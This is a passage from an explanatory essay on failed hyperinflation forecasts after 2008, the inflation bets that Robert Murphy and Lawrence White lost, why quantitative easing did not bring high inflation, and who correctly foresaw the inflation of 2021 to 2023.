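Friedman also misread the early 1980s, when he "kept predicting an inflation resurgence," according to a later newspaper column quoted by Mises Institute writers. Forecasters who had been right about the 1970s because they distrusted the Fed kept distrusting it after it changed course, whichever theory they held.

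### Faber, Schiff and Williams after 2008

In May 2009, when American consumer prices were lower than a year before, Faber told Bloomberg that the United States would have hyperinflation, with rates close to Zimbabwe's. CJR noted with some disbelief that Zimbabwe's inflation had last been reported at 231 million percent a year. Faber gave no date for his forecast. A reader commenting on Edward Harrison's post about it on the blog Naked Capitalism objected that a prediction without a time frame is not bold.

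Faber was right that the Fed would be slow to raise interest rates. It kept its policy rate near zero for another six and a half years, but inflation did not accelerate during that period and averaged less than 2 percent a year.

Peter Schiff was more careful about timing. At the end of 2009 he said he knew inflation would get worse in 2010, but that it might take until 2011 or 2012 to run out of control. He predicted that a currency crisis would then send prices, interest rates and unemployment "absolutely ballistic". Critics usually call this a forecast of hyperinflation, although the passage Heckmann quotes in *Peter Schiff is Wrong About Everything* contains neither that word nor a figure for inflation.

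The forecast was wrong even on a generous reading. Twelve-month inflation fell from 2.7 percent to 1.5 percent during 2010. By the end of 2012, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had fallen by more than half, and unemployment had fallen from almost 10 percent to just under 8 percent.

Schiff answered that the government designed the CPI to hide inflation. Heckmann, a hostile critic, checked this against the Billion Prices Project, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected prices from online shops. He found that the project's index rose by 7.1 percent and the CPI by 6.4 percent from the end of 2009 to early 2012. Even Schiff's own basket of twenty goods, which included a lot of food and fuel, rose by only 44 percent in a decade, compared with 117 percent in the 1970s.

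By 2013, according to MoneyWeek's *Peter Schiff: The next crisis looms*, Schiff expected foreign investors, especially the Chinese, to lose confidence in the dollar once they realised that the Fed would never stop creating money. He thought gold could reach $2,000 within a year, and he set a new deadline for the dollar's collapse, saying he would be "amazed" if it had not happened before 2017. Foreigners instead increased their holdings of Treasury bonds from about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2009 to $6 trillion at the end of 2016, when gold was below $1,200.

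John Williams runs ShadowStats, a subscription service that publishes alternatives to official statistics. In an update from about 2012 that the fund manager Cullen Roche reproduced, Williams predicted a "hyperinflationary great depression" that would start no later than 2014. Roche joked that Williams would move the date to 2018 once 2014 arrived.

Williams moved his forecast to 2015. In JT Long's interview *John Williams* (2014), he said that most of the year had gone as he expected, but that the dollar's strength had surprised him. He thought the official figures overstated growth, and that once the weakness became obvious, the Fed would have to create more money. The dollar would crash, and oil, gold and silver would rise sharply. In 2015 the dollar rose by about 9 percent, gold fell by about 12 percent, and oil fell by about 30 percent. Williams blamed the government's unfunded promises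 for the collapse he predicted, much as Irwin Schiff had in 1976, and did not claim to be applying Austrian theory.

### The bets

Austrian School economists made more modest forecasts in these years, and some agreed to bet on their predictions. A bet requires an exact outcome and a deadline, so the forecaster cannot later claim to have meant something else.

In a March 2009 article, Murphy wrote that he would not be surprised by double-digit unemployment and inflation by the end of that year. Unemployment did reach 10 percent in October. In another article that December, he speculated that powerful people were deliberately destroying the dollar to prepare Americans for a common North American currency. He mentioned double-digit inflation in passing, and Bryan Caplan challenged him to bet on it.

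Under the terms of the bet in Caplan (2009), Caplan would pay Murphy $100 at once if the CPI rose by at least 10 percent over any twelve months before January 2016. Otherwise, Murphy would pay Caplan $100 at the end of the period. Murphy insisted on using the headline index. Several readers warned him that he would win only devalued dollars. He replied that he would also get them earlier, and that he was going to win anyway.

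David Henderson then asked for a harder version of the bet, announced in Henderson (2009). The threshold was the same, but the stake was $500 and Murphy had only until January 2013. In the comments on Caplan's post, Henderson mentioned already having a similar bet with Peter Boettke. That bet covered a shorter period than Caplan's, so Boettke must have lost as well.

By October 2011 Murphy could see that prices were rising more slowly than he had predicted. In *Update on My Inflation Bets*, he blamed this on the euro-area crisis, which was sending frightened investors into dollars. He thought the bet with Henderson "may turn into a nailbiter" but said he would gladly make the one with Caplan again. Twelve-month inflation had just reached its peak of 3.9 percent. In late December 2012, with days left, he joked in the comments on DeLong's *Robert Murphy's Bet That Inflation Was Just Around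 the Corner* that he was hoping for a big week.

Murphy lost both bets. In *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy* (2016), Caplan calculated that prices had risen by 9.5 percent between January 2010 and November 2015, less in almost six years than Murphy had needed in one. Murphy would also have lost with a much later deadline, because inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in 2022.

White's forecast was closer to what happened. In February 2013 the Washington Post reported that he expected inflation to reach 5 percent before the end of the decade and eventually 10 percent. William Luther, whose dissertation White had supervised, was surprised and proposed a bet. White bet $50 at even odds that twelve-month inflation would reach 5 percent before 2020, with the stake adjusted for inflation. Luther won, as he recounted for AIER (2020). Inflation had averaged 1.55 percent and never gone above 2.95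 percent, and White owed him $55.49.

Inflation passed White's threshold in mid-2021, about a year and a half after the bet expired. Luther admits that he had sometimes expected to lose for a different reason: some prominent economists wanted the Fed to aim for higher inflation for a while to make up for the years below its target. Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard had suggested 6 percent.

Caplan and Luther said that the bond market had given them confidence. Ten-year breakeven inflation, the rate implied by the gap between the yields of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds, was about 2.3 percent when Murphy made his bets and 2.5 percent when White made his. Prices then rose about 1.8 percent a year over the ten years from December 2009 and about 2.6 percent a year over the ten years from February 2013, even with the high inflation of 2021 and 2022.

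The comparison is less damaging to White than it appears, because breakeven inflation is an average. Inflation could be 5 percent in one year and 2.2 percent in each of the other nine, and still average 2.5 percent, so White and the markets could both have been right. For Murphy's bets, a single year at 10 percent would have required about 1.5 percent in each of the other nine, which is possible but unlikely.

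Murphy originally forecast a decade of double-digit inflation, contrary to what the market expected. If he had been right from December 2009 on, an investor in inflation-protected bonds would have ended the decade with about twice as much as one in ordinary Treasury bonds. Anyone who really expected such high inflation could have made far more from inflation-protected bonds than from $600 in bets.

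### What followers of the advice gained and lost

Most of these forecasters advised buying gold and silver and avoiding dollar bonds. The next table shows rounded year-end prices and yields. The dollar index measures the dollar against the currencies of other rich countries, with March 1973 as 100.

| End of year | CPI inflation over the year | Gold, dollars an ounce | Ten-year Treasury yield | Dollar index |
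|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4.9 percent | 135 | 6.8 percent | 105 |
| 1979 | 13.3 percent | 510 | 10.3 percent | 86 |
| 1982 | 3.8 percent | 455 | 10.4 percent | 118 |
| 1986 | 1.1 percent | 390 | 7.2 percent | 104 |
| 2009 | 2.7 percent | 1,090 | 3.8 percent | 78 |
| 2012 | 1.7 percent | 1,660 | 1.8 percent | 80 |
| 2015 | 0.7 percent | 1,060 | 2.3 percent | 99 |
| 2020 | 1.4 percent | 1,890 | 0.9 percent | 90 |

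By 1974, readers who had followed Browne since 1970 or 1971 had seen gold-mining shares triple, silver double and Swiss francs gain as much as 60 percent against the dollar, according to Reason's *You Can Profit From a Monetary Crisis*. These gains required only the devaluation, which he had predicted with much more confidence than runaway inflation. He was too cautious about gold itself. In 1972, with the price between $65 and $70, he advised new buyers to wait for a fall below $55, but gold was close to $200 by the end of 1974.

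Later buyers' returns depended far more on timing. Gold rose almost elevenfold, from $35 an ounce in 1970 to $383 in 1990 (C2C Journal, 2016), while consumer prices roughly tripled. But it had touched $850 in January 1980, and someone who bought at that price and sold at the 1990 price lost more than half their money, or nearly three-quarters after inflation.

Smith recommended roughly half in silver, a third in gold and the rest in Swiss francs. $10,000 invested this way in mid-1977 would have grown to more than $40,000 by the end of 1979. An investor who trusted his forecast and held on until the end of 1987 would have had about $22,000. That beat inflation, as living expenses of $10,000 in mid-1977 had risen to about $19,000. Treasury bills, the kind of dollar investment he warned against, would have grown to about $25,000.

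The best advice in these years often came from people who had stopped believing forecasts of runaway inflation. Ruff thought the gold market had become a mania, so just after gold passed $400 in 1979, he told his subscribers they could hold, sell enough to recover their costs, or sell everything. The price then doubled in about three months, but fell back to around $300 within three years.

Ruff's admirers have since told a more flattering story. Mises Institute's *Decivilization and What To Do About It* says that he told people to sell near the peak of $850, and a biography from Penguin Random House, *Howard Ruff*, says that he sold in the late seventies with gold above $700. Gold did not reach $700 until January 1980. Unless Ruff bought back in and sold again, his own account from October 1979 is more reliable.

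Harry Schultz, another well-known gold adviser of the 1970s, gave up on gold in the early 1980s and recommended bonds. Crossing Wall Street's *The International Harry Schultz Letter* credits him with catching one of the greatest bond markets in history, which lasted twenty years. Rothbard had declared that the same market was headed for collapse.

Being right about a financial crisis did not guarantee a profit either. Mark Hulbert, who tracks the performance of investment newsletters, wrote in November 2008 that Schultz, Ruff and James Dines had been warning of such a crisis for decades. They did not make the large profits from it that one would have expected, according to Notable and Quotable's *Mark Hulbert on how the doomsayers got it wrong in 2008* (2008).

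After 2009, gold investors again made money for a few years, which helped the forecasters keep their audience. One of Murphy's readers said he had "made a killing" and thanked Murphy for recommending gold, silver and foreign currencies. The table shows approximately what $10,000 invested at the end of 2009 was worth later, with dividends and interest reinvested.

| Investment | End of 2012 | End of 2015 | End of 2020 |
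|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $15,200 | $9,700 | $17,400 |
| Ten-year Treasury bonds | $13,000 | $13,200 | $16,700 |
| Large American companies (S&P 500) | $13,600 | $20,800 | $42,200 |
| Needed to keep up with the CPI | $10,600 | $11,000 | $12,100 |

Until the end of 2012, a reader who bought gold because of a wrong inflation forecast was ahead of one who bought shares. Three years later, the gold was worth less than it had cost. By 2020 it had recovered and slightly outperformed the Treasury bonds that Schiff and others had told people to avoid, though inflation had been low throughout. Following the advice was costly mainly because it meant missing the rise in shares. At the end of 2014, Williams told people to avoid shares and hold gold and silver. Over the next six years, gold rose by a little more than half, while shares doubled.

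## Why the money created after 2008 did not bring high inflation

By mid-2013 the Fed had bought more than $2 trillion of long-term bonds, yet consumer prices had risen by only 1.5 percent a year over the previous five years. In *Why is US inflation so low?*, the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein (2013) wrote that people often asked him why so much new money had not caused more inflation. Part of the answer is the kind of money the Fed creates when it buys a bond.

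### What one bond purchase does

In the earlier example, the Fed buys a $1 million bond from a pension fund. The fund has no account at the Fed, so the Fed pays through the fund's bank.

| | Fed | Fund's bank | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in assets | Gains a $1 million bond | Gains $1 million of reserves | Loses a $1 million bond, gains a $1 million deposit |
| Change in debts | Owes $1 million of reserves to the bank | Owes a $1 million deposit to the fund | None |

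The fund is no richer, because it has only exchanged a bond for a deposit. Its bank can now make a loan, but lending does not reduce the total reserves of the banking system. If the bank lends $500,000 to a builder, it credits a new deposit to the builder's account. When the builder pays a supplier who uses another bank, $500,000 of reserves moves to that bank, and the two banks together still hold $1 million of reserves. The total falls only if customers withdraw banknotes, money moves into an account outside the banking system, such as the Treasury's account at the Fed, or the Fed reduces its lending or bond holdings. A large stock of reserves therefore shows that the Fed has bought many bonds, not that banks have refused to lend.

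Lending does affect how many of those reserves are "excess", meaning more than the rules require. In those years large banks had to hold reserves equal to 10 percent of most checking deposits. Excess reserves peaked at almost $2.7 trillion in 2014. To use them up, banks would have had to create about $27 trillion of new checking deposits, at a time when all currency and checking deposits totaled about $3 trillion. Textbooks taught that banks would keep lending until they ran out of excess reserves, and anyone who believed this had good reason to expect very high inflation.

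### How far each kind of money grew

In August 2008 the monetary base consisted almost entirely of banknotes. Banks held only $2 billion of excess reserves, according to the Federal Reserve's *Aggregate Reserves of Depository Institutions and the Monetary Base* (2009). The base then almost doubled in four months, mostly because of emergency loans rather than bond purchases. By December 2015, after three rounds of QE, reserve balances were $2.4 trillion (Federal Reserve, 2016).

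The table also includes M1, which is narrower than M2 and covers currency and checking deposits. The M1 and M2 figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* (2009) and *Money Stock Revisions* (2016).

| | August 2008 | December 2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary base | $847 billion | $3,836 billion | 353 percent |
| M1 | $1,392 billion | $3,082 billion | 121 percent |
| M2 | $7,687 billion | $12,299 billion | 60 percent |
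| Bank loans | $6,937 billion | about $8,600 billion | about 24 percent |
| GDP in current dollars, yearly rate | about $14.9 trillion | about $18.4 trillion | about 24 percent |
| Consumer price index | 219.1 | 236.5 | 8 percent |

The price figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2008) and its *CPI Detailed Report* for December 2015. They slightly understate inflation because they start in August 2008, when oil was very expensive. From December 2008, after oil prices had fallen sharply, consumer prices rose by 12.5 percent in seven years, or 1.7 percent a year.

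Economists relate money to prices with the equation *MV* = *PY*, where *M* is the quantity of money, *V* is velocity, *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. Velocity is the number of times an average dollar is spent on new goods and services in a year. *PY* is GDP in current dollars, so velocity equals GDP divided by the quantity of money.

| | August 2008 | December 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
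| Velocity of the base (GDP divided by base) | 17.6 | 4.8 | −73 percent |
| Velocity of M2 (GDP divided by M2) | 1.94 | 1.50 | −23 percent |
| Money multiplier (M2 divided by base) | 9.1 | 3.2 | −65 percent |

Real output grew by about 11 percent over the period. If the velocity of the monetary base had not changed, prices would have roughly quadrupled. Yi Wen and Maria Arias did a similar calculation in the St. Louis Fed's *What Does Money Velocity Tell Us about Low Inflation in the U.S.?* (2014) and found that with constant velocity, inflation would have been about 31 percent a year between 2008 and 2013, close to the 25 percent that Murphy had once guessed.

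M2 gives a much milder result. If households and firms had kept spending their money as quickly as before, with M2 velocity staying at 1.94, prices would have risen by about 44 percent, or 5 percent a year. The growth in M2 would therefore not have produced a decade of double-digit inflation.

The velocity of the base equals the velocity of M2 times the multiplier, which is the ratio of M2 to the base. In proportional terms, about four-fifths of the fall in base velocity in the table came from the lower multiplier and one-fifth from slower spending of M2. Much of the fall in the multiplier followed directly from how the Fed's bond purchases are counted. When the Fed buys a bond from a pension fund, the base and M2 grow by the same dollar amount, but that amount is a much larger percentage of the base, so the ratio falls.

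### Was inflation higher than the official figures?

Murphy's *Crying Wolf on (Hyper)Inflation?*, a chapter of his Mises Institute book *Understanding Money Mechanics*, later reviewed eight popular explanations for why reported inflation stayed low. Only one of them, that prices soared and the government hid it, would mean the forecasts were right.

The usual source for this claim is John Williams's ShadowStats. In his best-known series, which he says follows the government's 1980 methods, inflation was roughly seven percentage points above the official rate in these years.

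The Bureau of Labor Statistics has changed how it calculates the CPI. Since 1999, for instance, its formula has allowed for shoppers who switch to a cheaper variety of apple when their usual one becomes more expensive. Bureau economists John Greenlees and Robert McClelland estimated in 2008 that this change lowered measured inflation by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Before the change, most experts had worried that the CPI overstated inflation. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that it was overstating increases in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

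Independent price data support the official figures. According to a newspaper column quoted by Henderson (2012), the Billion Prices Project, MIT's index of online prices, showed inflation slightly below the official 1.7 percent in June 2012. Heckmann had found that the project's measure of inflation was slightly above the CPI over a longer period. The index is a poor check on rents or doctors' fees because online shops sell mostly goods, but it would still have shown a gap of seven points a year if that gap included goods prices.

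GDP is another check on the CPI. If prices had risen seven points a year faster than the CPI from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, they would have risen by about 80 percent. Total spending in dollars rose by only about a quarter, so real output would have fallen by about 30 percent, more than in the Great Depression. Unemployment actually fell over those years, from 7.3 to 5 percent.

When a reader complained that the CPI ignores or obscures necessities such as food, heating and health care, Henderson replied that it includes all three. People who spend an unusually large share of their income on goods whose prices are rising fast can have a higher personal inflation rate, but that does not make the average wrong. Murphy also rejects mismeasurement as a full explanation, noting that most drivers could buy gas for $3 a gallon or less in 2010, which would have been impossible if the more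 serious warnings had come true.

### Idle workers and the demand for money

Keynesians attributed low inflation to high unemployment. When unemployment is 10 percent, as it was in October 2009, a firm that gets more orders can hire people without raising wages, so extra spending increases output before it increases prices.

Murphy's counterexample is May 1975, when unemployment was 9 percent and inflation 9.3 percent. High unemployment does not prevent inflation if people already expect it or if oil has become much more expensive. High unemployment also explains the low inflation of 2010 better than that of 2015. By December 2015 unemployment had halved, but twelve-month inflation was only 0.7 percent, mostly because oil was cheap. Energy prices had fallen 12.6 percent over the year, and inflation without food and energy was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even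 that rate was modest after seven years of near-zero interest rates.

Another explanation is that people wanted to hold more money. Murphy calls this "necessarily correct", because money would have lost value if its supply had grown faster than the demand for it. For the same reason, it explains nothing until someone shows why demand rose. Murphy admits that people can be sure they have applied it correctly only in hindsight.

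Fear explains the first part of the period well. In *Money and Velocity During Financial Crises*, Anderson, Bordo and Duca model velocity as falling when a crisis makes investors uncertain and later returning to normal. In a 2015 presentation comparing the Great Recession with the Great Depression, Anderson and colleagues said that demand for money had grown more than its supply, holding back total spending.

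But fear does not explain why velocity was still falling in 2015, when share prices had more than doubled from their low. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2016) noted that velocity usually rises after a recession and took its continued fall as a sign of weak confidence. Low interest rates more plausibly explain the fall in those later years. When savings accounts and Treasury bills pay almost nothing, savers give up very little by leaving money in the bank.

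Wen and Arias also blamed low rates, and added that the Fed had "reinforced the recession" by keeping them so low. Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”* objected that they treated money creation and low interest rates as separate policies, when the Fed could hardly have increased the money stock by 33 percent a year without pushing rates down. In TheMoneyIllusion's *Don’t show this St. Louis Fed article to Nick Rowe* (2014), Sumner wrote, more sarcastically, that the recovery would have been much faster if the Fed had raised rates in 2011, the year the European Central Bank raised its rates and the euro area went back into recession.

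A more careful version of the inflation warning is that velocity would return to normal while the extra money was still there. Bordo, Duca and Jones discuss a model of this kind, called P-star, in which prices drift towards the level they would reach if velocity and output were at their long-run values. If M2 velocity had gone back from 1.50 to 1.94 at the end of 2015 with output and M2 unchanged, prices would have risen by about 30 percent. That would have been a serious but one-time increase, and the Fed could have reduced M2 in the meantime. Using the model also requires knowing the long-run velocity, which may have fallen.

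In 2012 Murphy suggested a different defence, that perhaps the Fed had created a lot of inflation but prices would otherwise have fallen further than he had expected. Brad DeLong agreed with the first part in a comment on Murphy's post. He thought prices would have been about 10 percent lower if the Fed had kept its balance sheet at $700 billion, with disastrous effects on jobs. But he gave most of the credit to the cut in short-term interest rates from 5 percent to zero and said economists disputed whether QE did anything. If DeLong was right about the 10 percent, this defence covers only a small part of Murphy's error, since a decade of 10 percent inflation would have raised prices by about 160 percent.

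### Why did banks keep so many reserves?

Some economists argue that QE was just a swap of one safe asset for another. If the Fed buys $10 billion of Treasury bills that pay almost nothing, it replaces bills that were almost as good as money with $10 billion of reserves that also pay almost nothing. Murphy notes that Eugene Fama, a free-market economist at the University of Chicago, took this view along with many Keynesians.

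Murphy answers with an example in which the Fed offers $100,000 for any 2010 Ford pickup. Each sale would be an even swap at the market price, but the Fed's offer would have set that price and made the owners richer. He is right that an even swap can affect the economy, especially since the Fed bought mostly long-term bonds and mortgage securities, which are not close substitutes for cash. But QE probably lowered ten-year yields by only about one percentage point in total. Cheaper borrowing and higher bond prices encourage some extra spending, but far too little to cause double-digit inflation.

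Another explanation is that in October 2008 the Fed began paying banks interest on their reserves. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, gives this as the first reason why growth in the monetary base did not lead to double-digit inflation. Horwitz thought the Fed had introduced the payments to avoid inflation while it rescued the banks, by making them more willing to hold reserves.

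Murphy doubts that interest on reserves can explain so much. The rate was 0.25 percent from mid-December 2008 to mid-December 2015, so $2.7 trillion of excess reserves earned banks less than $7 billion a year. A bank would not have refused a reliable customer a 4 percent mortgage to earn 0.25 percent on reserves. Japan's experience supports his doubt. *Funding Quantitative Easing to Target Inflation* (Reis 2016) dates the start of large-scale QE there to March 2001. One of Murphy's readers passed on Krugman's point that most of Japan's new money also ended up as reserves, although the Bank of Japan paid no interest on them.

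The interest rate on reserves was low, but Treasury bills often paid 0.1 percent or less, so banks had no reason to exchange reserves for bills. According to a post on Econlib, base money used to be a "hot potato", which banks passed on quickly because it earned nothing while other safe assets paid interest. Since 2008 reserves have paid at least as much as those assets, so the Fed can create far more reserves without causing much inflation.

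Interest on reserves also weakens the argument that the reserves would eventually cause high inflation. When the Fed raised its policy rate in late 2015, it paid banks more on their reserves and kept its bond holdings roughly constant for about two years. It did not have to either sell all its bonds or let banks lend without limit, as many forecasters had assumed it would.

How much banks lend depends mainly on how many good borrowers they can find and how much capital they have to absorb losses. Lending shrank after the crisis, then grew by only 1.4 percent in 2011, 2.8 percent in 2012 and 2.2 percent in 2013, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Assets and Liabilities of Commercial Banks in the United States* (2016). Growth rose to 6.8 percent in 2014 and 7.6 percent in 2015, while the Federal Reserve was still paying banks 0.25 percent on trillions of dollars of reserves. This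 increase is hard to explain if the interest payments had been holding back lending.

Rothbard had described a similar case in *The Mystery of Banking*. He wrote that banks stay "fully loaned up unless highly unusual circumstances prevail", and gave the 1930s as the exception, when frightened banks could find few borrowers they trusted. Anyone who relied on Rothbard in 2009 could therefore have found a reason in his book not to expect lending to surge after a banking panic. A reader quoted the passage in a comment on Murphy's 2012 post.

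The public had plenty of new money after 2008 but did not spend it as fast as before. Many people say, more simply, that the new money never left the banks. Reserves did account for about four-fifths of the growth in the base, but Murphy points out that M1, which the public holds, also grew rapidly. M2 grew by $4.6 trillion, almost three times as much as bank loans, partly because the Fed's purchases from pension funds and other investors created deposits directly.

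### Money in the stock market, and "not yet"

Murphy points out that money does not stay in the stock market, which is a problem for the popular explanation that the new money went into shares and houses instead of groceries. When someone buys $1,000 of shares, the seller receives the $1,000 and can spend it on anything. One of Murphy's readers replied that sellers might keep buying other shares and bonds for years. That is possible, but it amounts to saying that investors wanted to hold more money, and it gives no reason to expect the spending to reach shops at any particular time.

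Asset prices also did not all rise as this explanation requires. Shares rose strongly, but at the end of 2015 national house prices were still about 5 percent below their 2006 peak, and oil cost about a third of what it had in August 2008. The claim that easy money distorted share prices is closer to Austrian business cycle theory than the claim that it would double the price of food, but Murphy and Schiff had forecast a rise in consumer prices.

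Murphy's last explanation is that the warnings will eventually prove right. In 2014 he still called low inflation a "calm before the storm". He had originally forecast that investors would expect the money held by the public to soar and would try to get rid of dollars, raising prices before banks had lent very much. He later wrote in *“Reason” Symposium on Predictions of Price Inflation* that people had instead kept expecting low inflation, so the process never started.

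Someone who predicted high inflation without giving a date can fairly say that it has not happened yet, but few of the people who warned of it were that cautious. Murphy concedes in his chapter that most of them led their audiences to expect it within a few years. Inflation did rise sharply in 2021, after the government sent money directly to households during the pandemic. It had done so on a much smaller scale after 2008.

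### What other schools expected

Krugman and other Keynesians correctly said that QE would not cause high inflation, but many also expected prices to fall. In February 2010 Krugman posted a graph of declining inflation and warned, "Japan, here we come." Five months later he acknowledged that the standard Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment, predicted accelerating deflation in a long slump. Inflation excluding food and energy fell to 0.6 percent that October and then recovered. Headline inflation fell below zero in 2009 and briefly in early 2015, both times after a collapse in oil prices.

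Keynesians had wrongly expected prices to fall. One explanation they gave for why this didn't happen was that employers rarely cut wages. Their error was much smaller than Murphy's. A forecast that prices would fall by 1 percent a year after 2009 was off by about 3 points a year, compared with about 8 points for a forecast of 10 percent inflation.

John Cochrane (2016), in *deflation puzzle*, wrote that there was no more sign of a "deflation vortex" than of hyperinflation. In another article, he argues that simple "new-Keynesian" models, in which people base their decisions on what they expect to happen, do better. These models predict that inflation stays stable when interest rates do not move and that QE makes no difference. They fit the result well, but Cochrane was explaining it afterwards. In 2011 he had warned that investors might lose faith in US government debt and that a burst of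 inflation could follow.

Monetarists were divided. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, had warned of inflation in 2009. In Project Syndicate's *When Inflation Doves Cry*, he conceded that the people who forecast low inflation had been right so far, but asked whether they were "just lucky". He thought it unwise to throw out centuries of monetary experience. The record of M2 partly answers his reasonable question, because a monetarist who watched M2 instead of the monetary base had no reason to expect 10 percent inflation.

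Sumner was one of the "market monetarists", a name the economist Lars Christensen gave the group in 2010. They judge monetary policy by what markets expect to happen to inflation and spending, and deny that low interest rates mean easy money. In 2008 these expectations were an early sign that policy was too tight. Ten-year breakeven inflation had already fallen to 1.95 percent just before Lehman failed, and was about 0.1 percent at the end of the year, according to Glasner's blog, Uneasy Money. Glasner thinks the Fed made matters worse that October when it began to pay interest on reserves, because this cancelled the benefit of its rate cut.

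Breakeven inflation dipped again in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and each time the Fed responded with more support. Forecasts of deflation may therefore have failed partly because the Fed acted on the same warning signs. But the bond market was not always accurate. Prices rose by about 1.8 percent a year in the ten years after 2008, far more than the 0.1 percent implied by breakeven inflation at its lowest, when panicked investors were selling inflation-protected bonds at whatever price they could get.

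In *Inflationistas and liquidity trappers* (TheMoneyIllusion, 2014), Sumner claimed that only market monetarism could explain all the major facts of the previous six years. He pointed out that Switzerland and Japan had weakened their currencies with interest rates near zero, which some Keynesians had thought monetary policy could no longer do. That is good evidence that central banks still had some power, though Japan continued to miss its 2 percent inflation target.

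Followers of Austrian theory who expected credit to shrink made better forecasts than those who expected high inflation. Boyapati's 2010 argument that banks would be reluctant to lend fits the loan figures well until about 2013. Shedlock was right to dismiss hyperinflation, but the deflation he saw was in credit, and consumer prices rose by 3 percent in 2011. Both men paid attention to how much banks were lending, while Murphy expected the reserves to turn into loans.

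## The inflation of 2021 to 2023 and the forecasts standing in 2026

In 2020 and 2021 the government gave new money directly to households, which it had hardly done after 2008. It sent most adults $1,200 in the spring of 2020, $600 around the end of that year and $1,400 in March 2021. These payments totaled more than $800 billion, compared with about $100 billion for the tax rebates of 2008. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for four months and lent small firms about $800 billion, most of which they never had to repay. In April 2020 total personal income rose by more than 10 percent, even though unemployment reached 14.8 percent.

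The Treasury sold bonds to pay for this, and the Fed bought bonds on a similar scale. Unlike a pension fund that sells a bond to the Fed, a family that received a $1,400 payment gave up nothing. M2 grew by about 27 percent in the year to February 2021. M2 had taken almost three and a half years to grow that much after August 2008.

Goods also became scarcer. Households that could not go to restaurants ordered furniture and electronics, while the pandemic closed factories and clogged ports. Car makers ran short of computer chips, and by June 2021 used cars cost 45 percent more than a year earlier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then pushed up fuel and grain prices.

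| Month | CPI inflation | M2 growth over the year | Top of the Fed's target range | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 2.3 percent | 7 percent | 1.75 percent | 3.5 percent |
| February 2021 | 1.7 percent | 27 percent | 0.25 percent | 6.2 percent |
| December 2021 | 7.0 percent | 12 percent | 0.25 percent | 3.9 percent |
| June 2022 | 9.1 percent | 6 percent | 1.75 percent | 3.6 percent |
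| December 2022 | 6.5 percent | −1 percent | 4.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| June 2023 | 3.0 percent | −4 percent | 5.25 percent | 3.6 percent |

This was the worst American inflation in four decades, but it was never close to hyperinflation. In the worst month, June 2022, prices rose about 1.3 percent. From February 2020 to October 2026 they rose 30 percent, which would take about 20 days at Cagan's hyperinflation threshold of 50 percent a month.

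There was no crack-up boom either. The velocity of M2, which would rise sharply if people fled the dollar, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 in the spring of 2020 and did not return to 1.4 until 2024. Households spent their extra money and then held dollars much as they had before the pandemic.

### Who saw it coming?

In April 2022, with inflation at 8.5 percent, Murphy published *Keynesians and Market Monetarists Didn't See Inflation Coming* in Mises Wire. He began by calling his own lost bets his "hands-down worst professional mistake". He then turned to Krugman, whose June 2021 column was titled "The Week Inflation Panic Died". In December 2021, Krugman admitted that inflation would last longer than he had expected, but said that those who had predicted it were "arguably right for the wrong reasons".

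Murphy also criticized Sumner, who had announced a "golden age" of central banking in January 2020 and expected inflation to stay close to 2 percent for decades. Sumner could say in his defense that nobody foresaw the pandemic, but Murphy replied that Sumner had still put too much faith in central bankers. The bond market, which Sumner trusts and which had predicted inflation better than Murphy in 2009, also underestimated it this time. Five-year breakeven inflation was about 2 percent at the start of 2021, and prices then rose by about 4.5 percent a year over the next five years.

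Murphy was right about both men. But he named no Austrian who had predicted in 2020 or early 2021 that inflation would pass a certain level by a certain date. He wrote only that "generally speaking" the school had been warning that the Fed's policies threatened the dollar. Austrians had been giving those warnings since 2009, so they would have looked right whenever inflation rose. White's forecast was the nearest to a dated Austrian one, but its deadline was about a year and a half too early.

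The most useful forecasts came from elsewhere.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Congdon, British monetarist | Spring 2020 | Inflation of roughly 5 to 10 percent within two or three years | A peak of 9.1 percent in June 2022 |
| Lawrence Summers, former Treasury secretary | February and March 2021 | A serious risk of the worst inflationary pressure in a generation | The highest inflation in 40 years |
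| Fed officials | March 2021 | 2.4 percent in 2021 and 2.0 percent in 2022, on the Fed's preferred index | Close to 6 percent in both years |
| Steve Hanke and John Greenwood, monetarists | July 2021 | 6 percent or more, perhaps as high as 9 | 7.0 percent in December 2021, 9.1 percent at the peak |

Congdon's forecast was the most impressive because he made it when prices were falling and most economists feared a depression. He reasoned that banks, households and firms would end up with far more broad money than they wanted to hold, and would spend the excess until higher prices made them willing to hold it. Hanke, whose table of hyperinflations appears earlier, made the same argument with Greenwood, but inflation had already passed 5 percent when they wrote.

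In a February 2021 article for the Washington Post, Summers compared the government's support with the shortfall in the economy's income, without using money-supply figures. In 2009 the stimulus had been worth about half the monthly shortfall. In early 2021 the shortfall was about $50 billion a month and shrinking, and the new support would come to about $150 billion a month. In March he gave a one-in-three chance each to rising inflation, a recession caused by the Fed's efforts to prevent it, and strong growth without either.

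Summers and Hanke were less accurate about what followed. In June 2022 Summers said that ending the inflation would take about five years of unemployment above 5 percent, or one year at 10 percent. That August, Hanke pointed to the halt in money growth and predicted a "whopper" of a recession in 2023. Inflation fell to 3 percent within a year, unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout 2023, and there was no recession. Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal in October 2022 had also thought a recession likely, putting the chance of one within a year at 63 percent.

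### Supply, deficits or money?

Krugman's "wrong reasons" remark raises the fair question of whether shortages caused the inflation. If they did, people who had warned about money and deficits were merely lucky.

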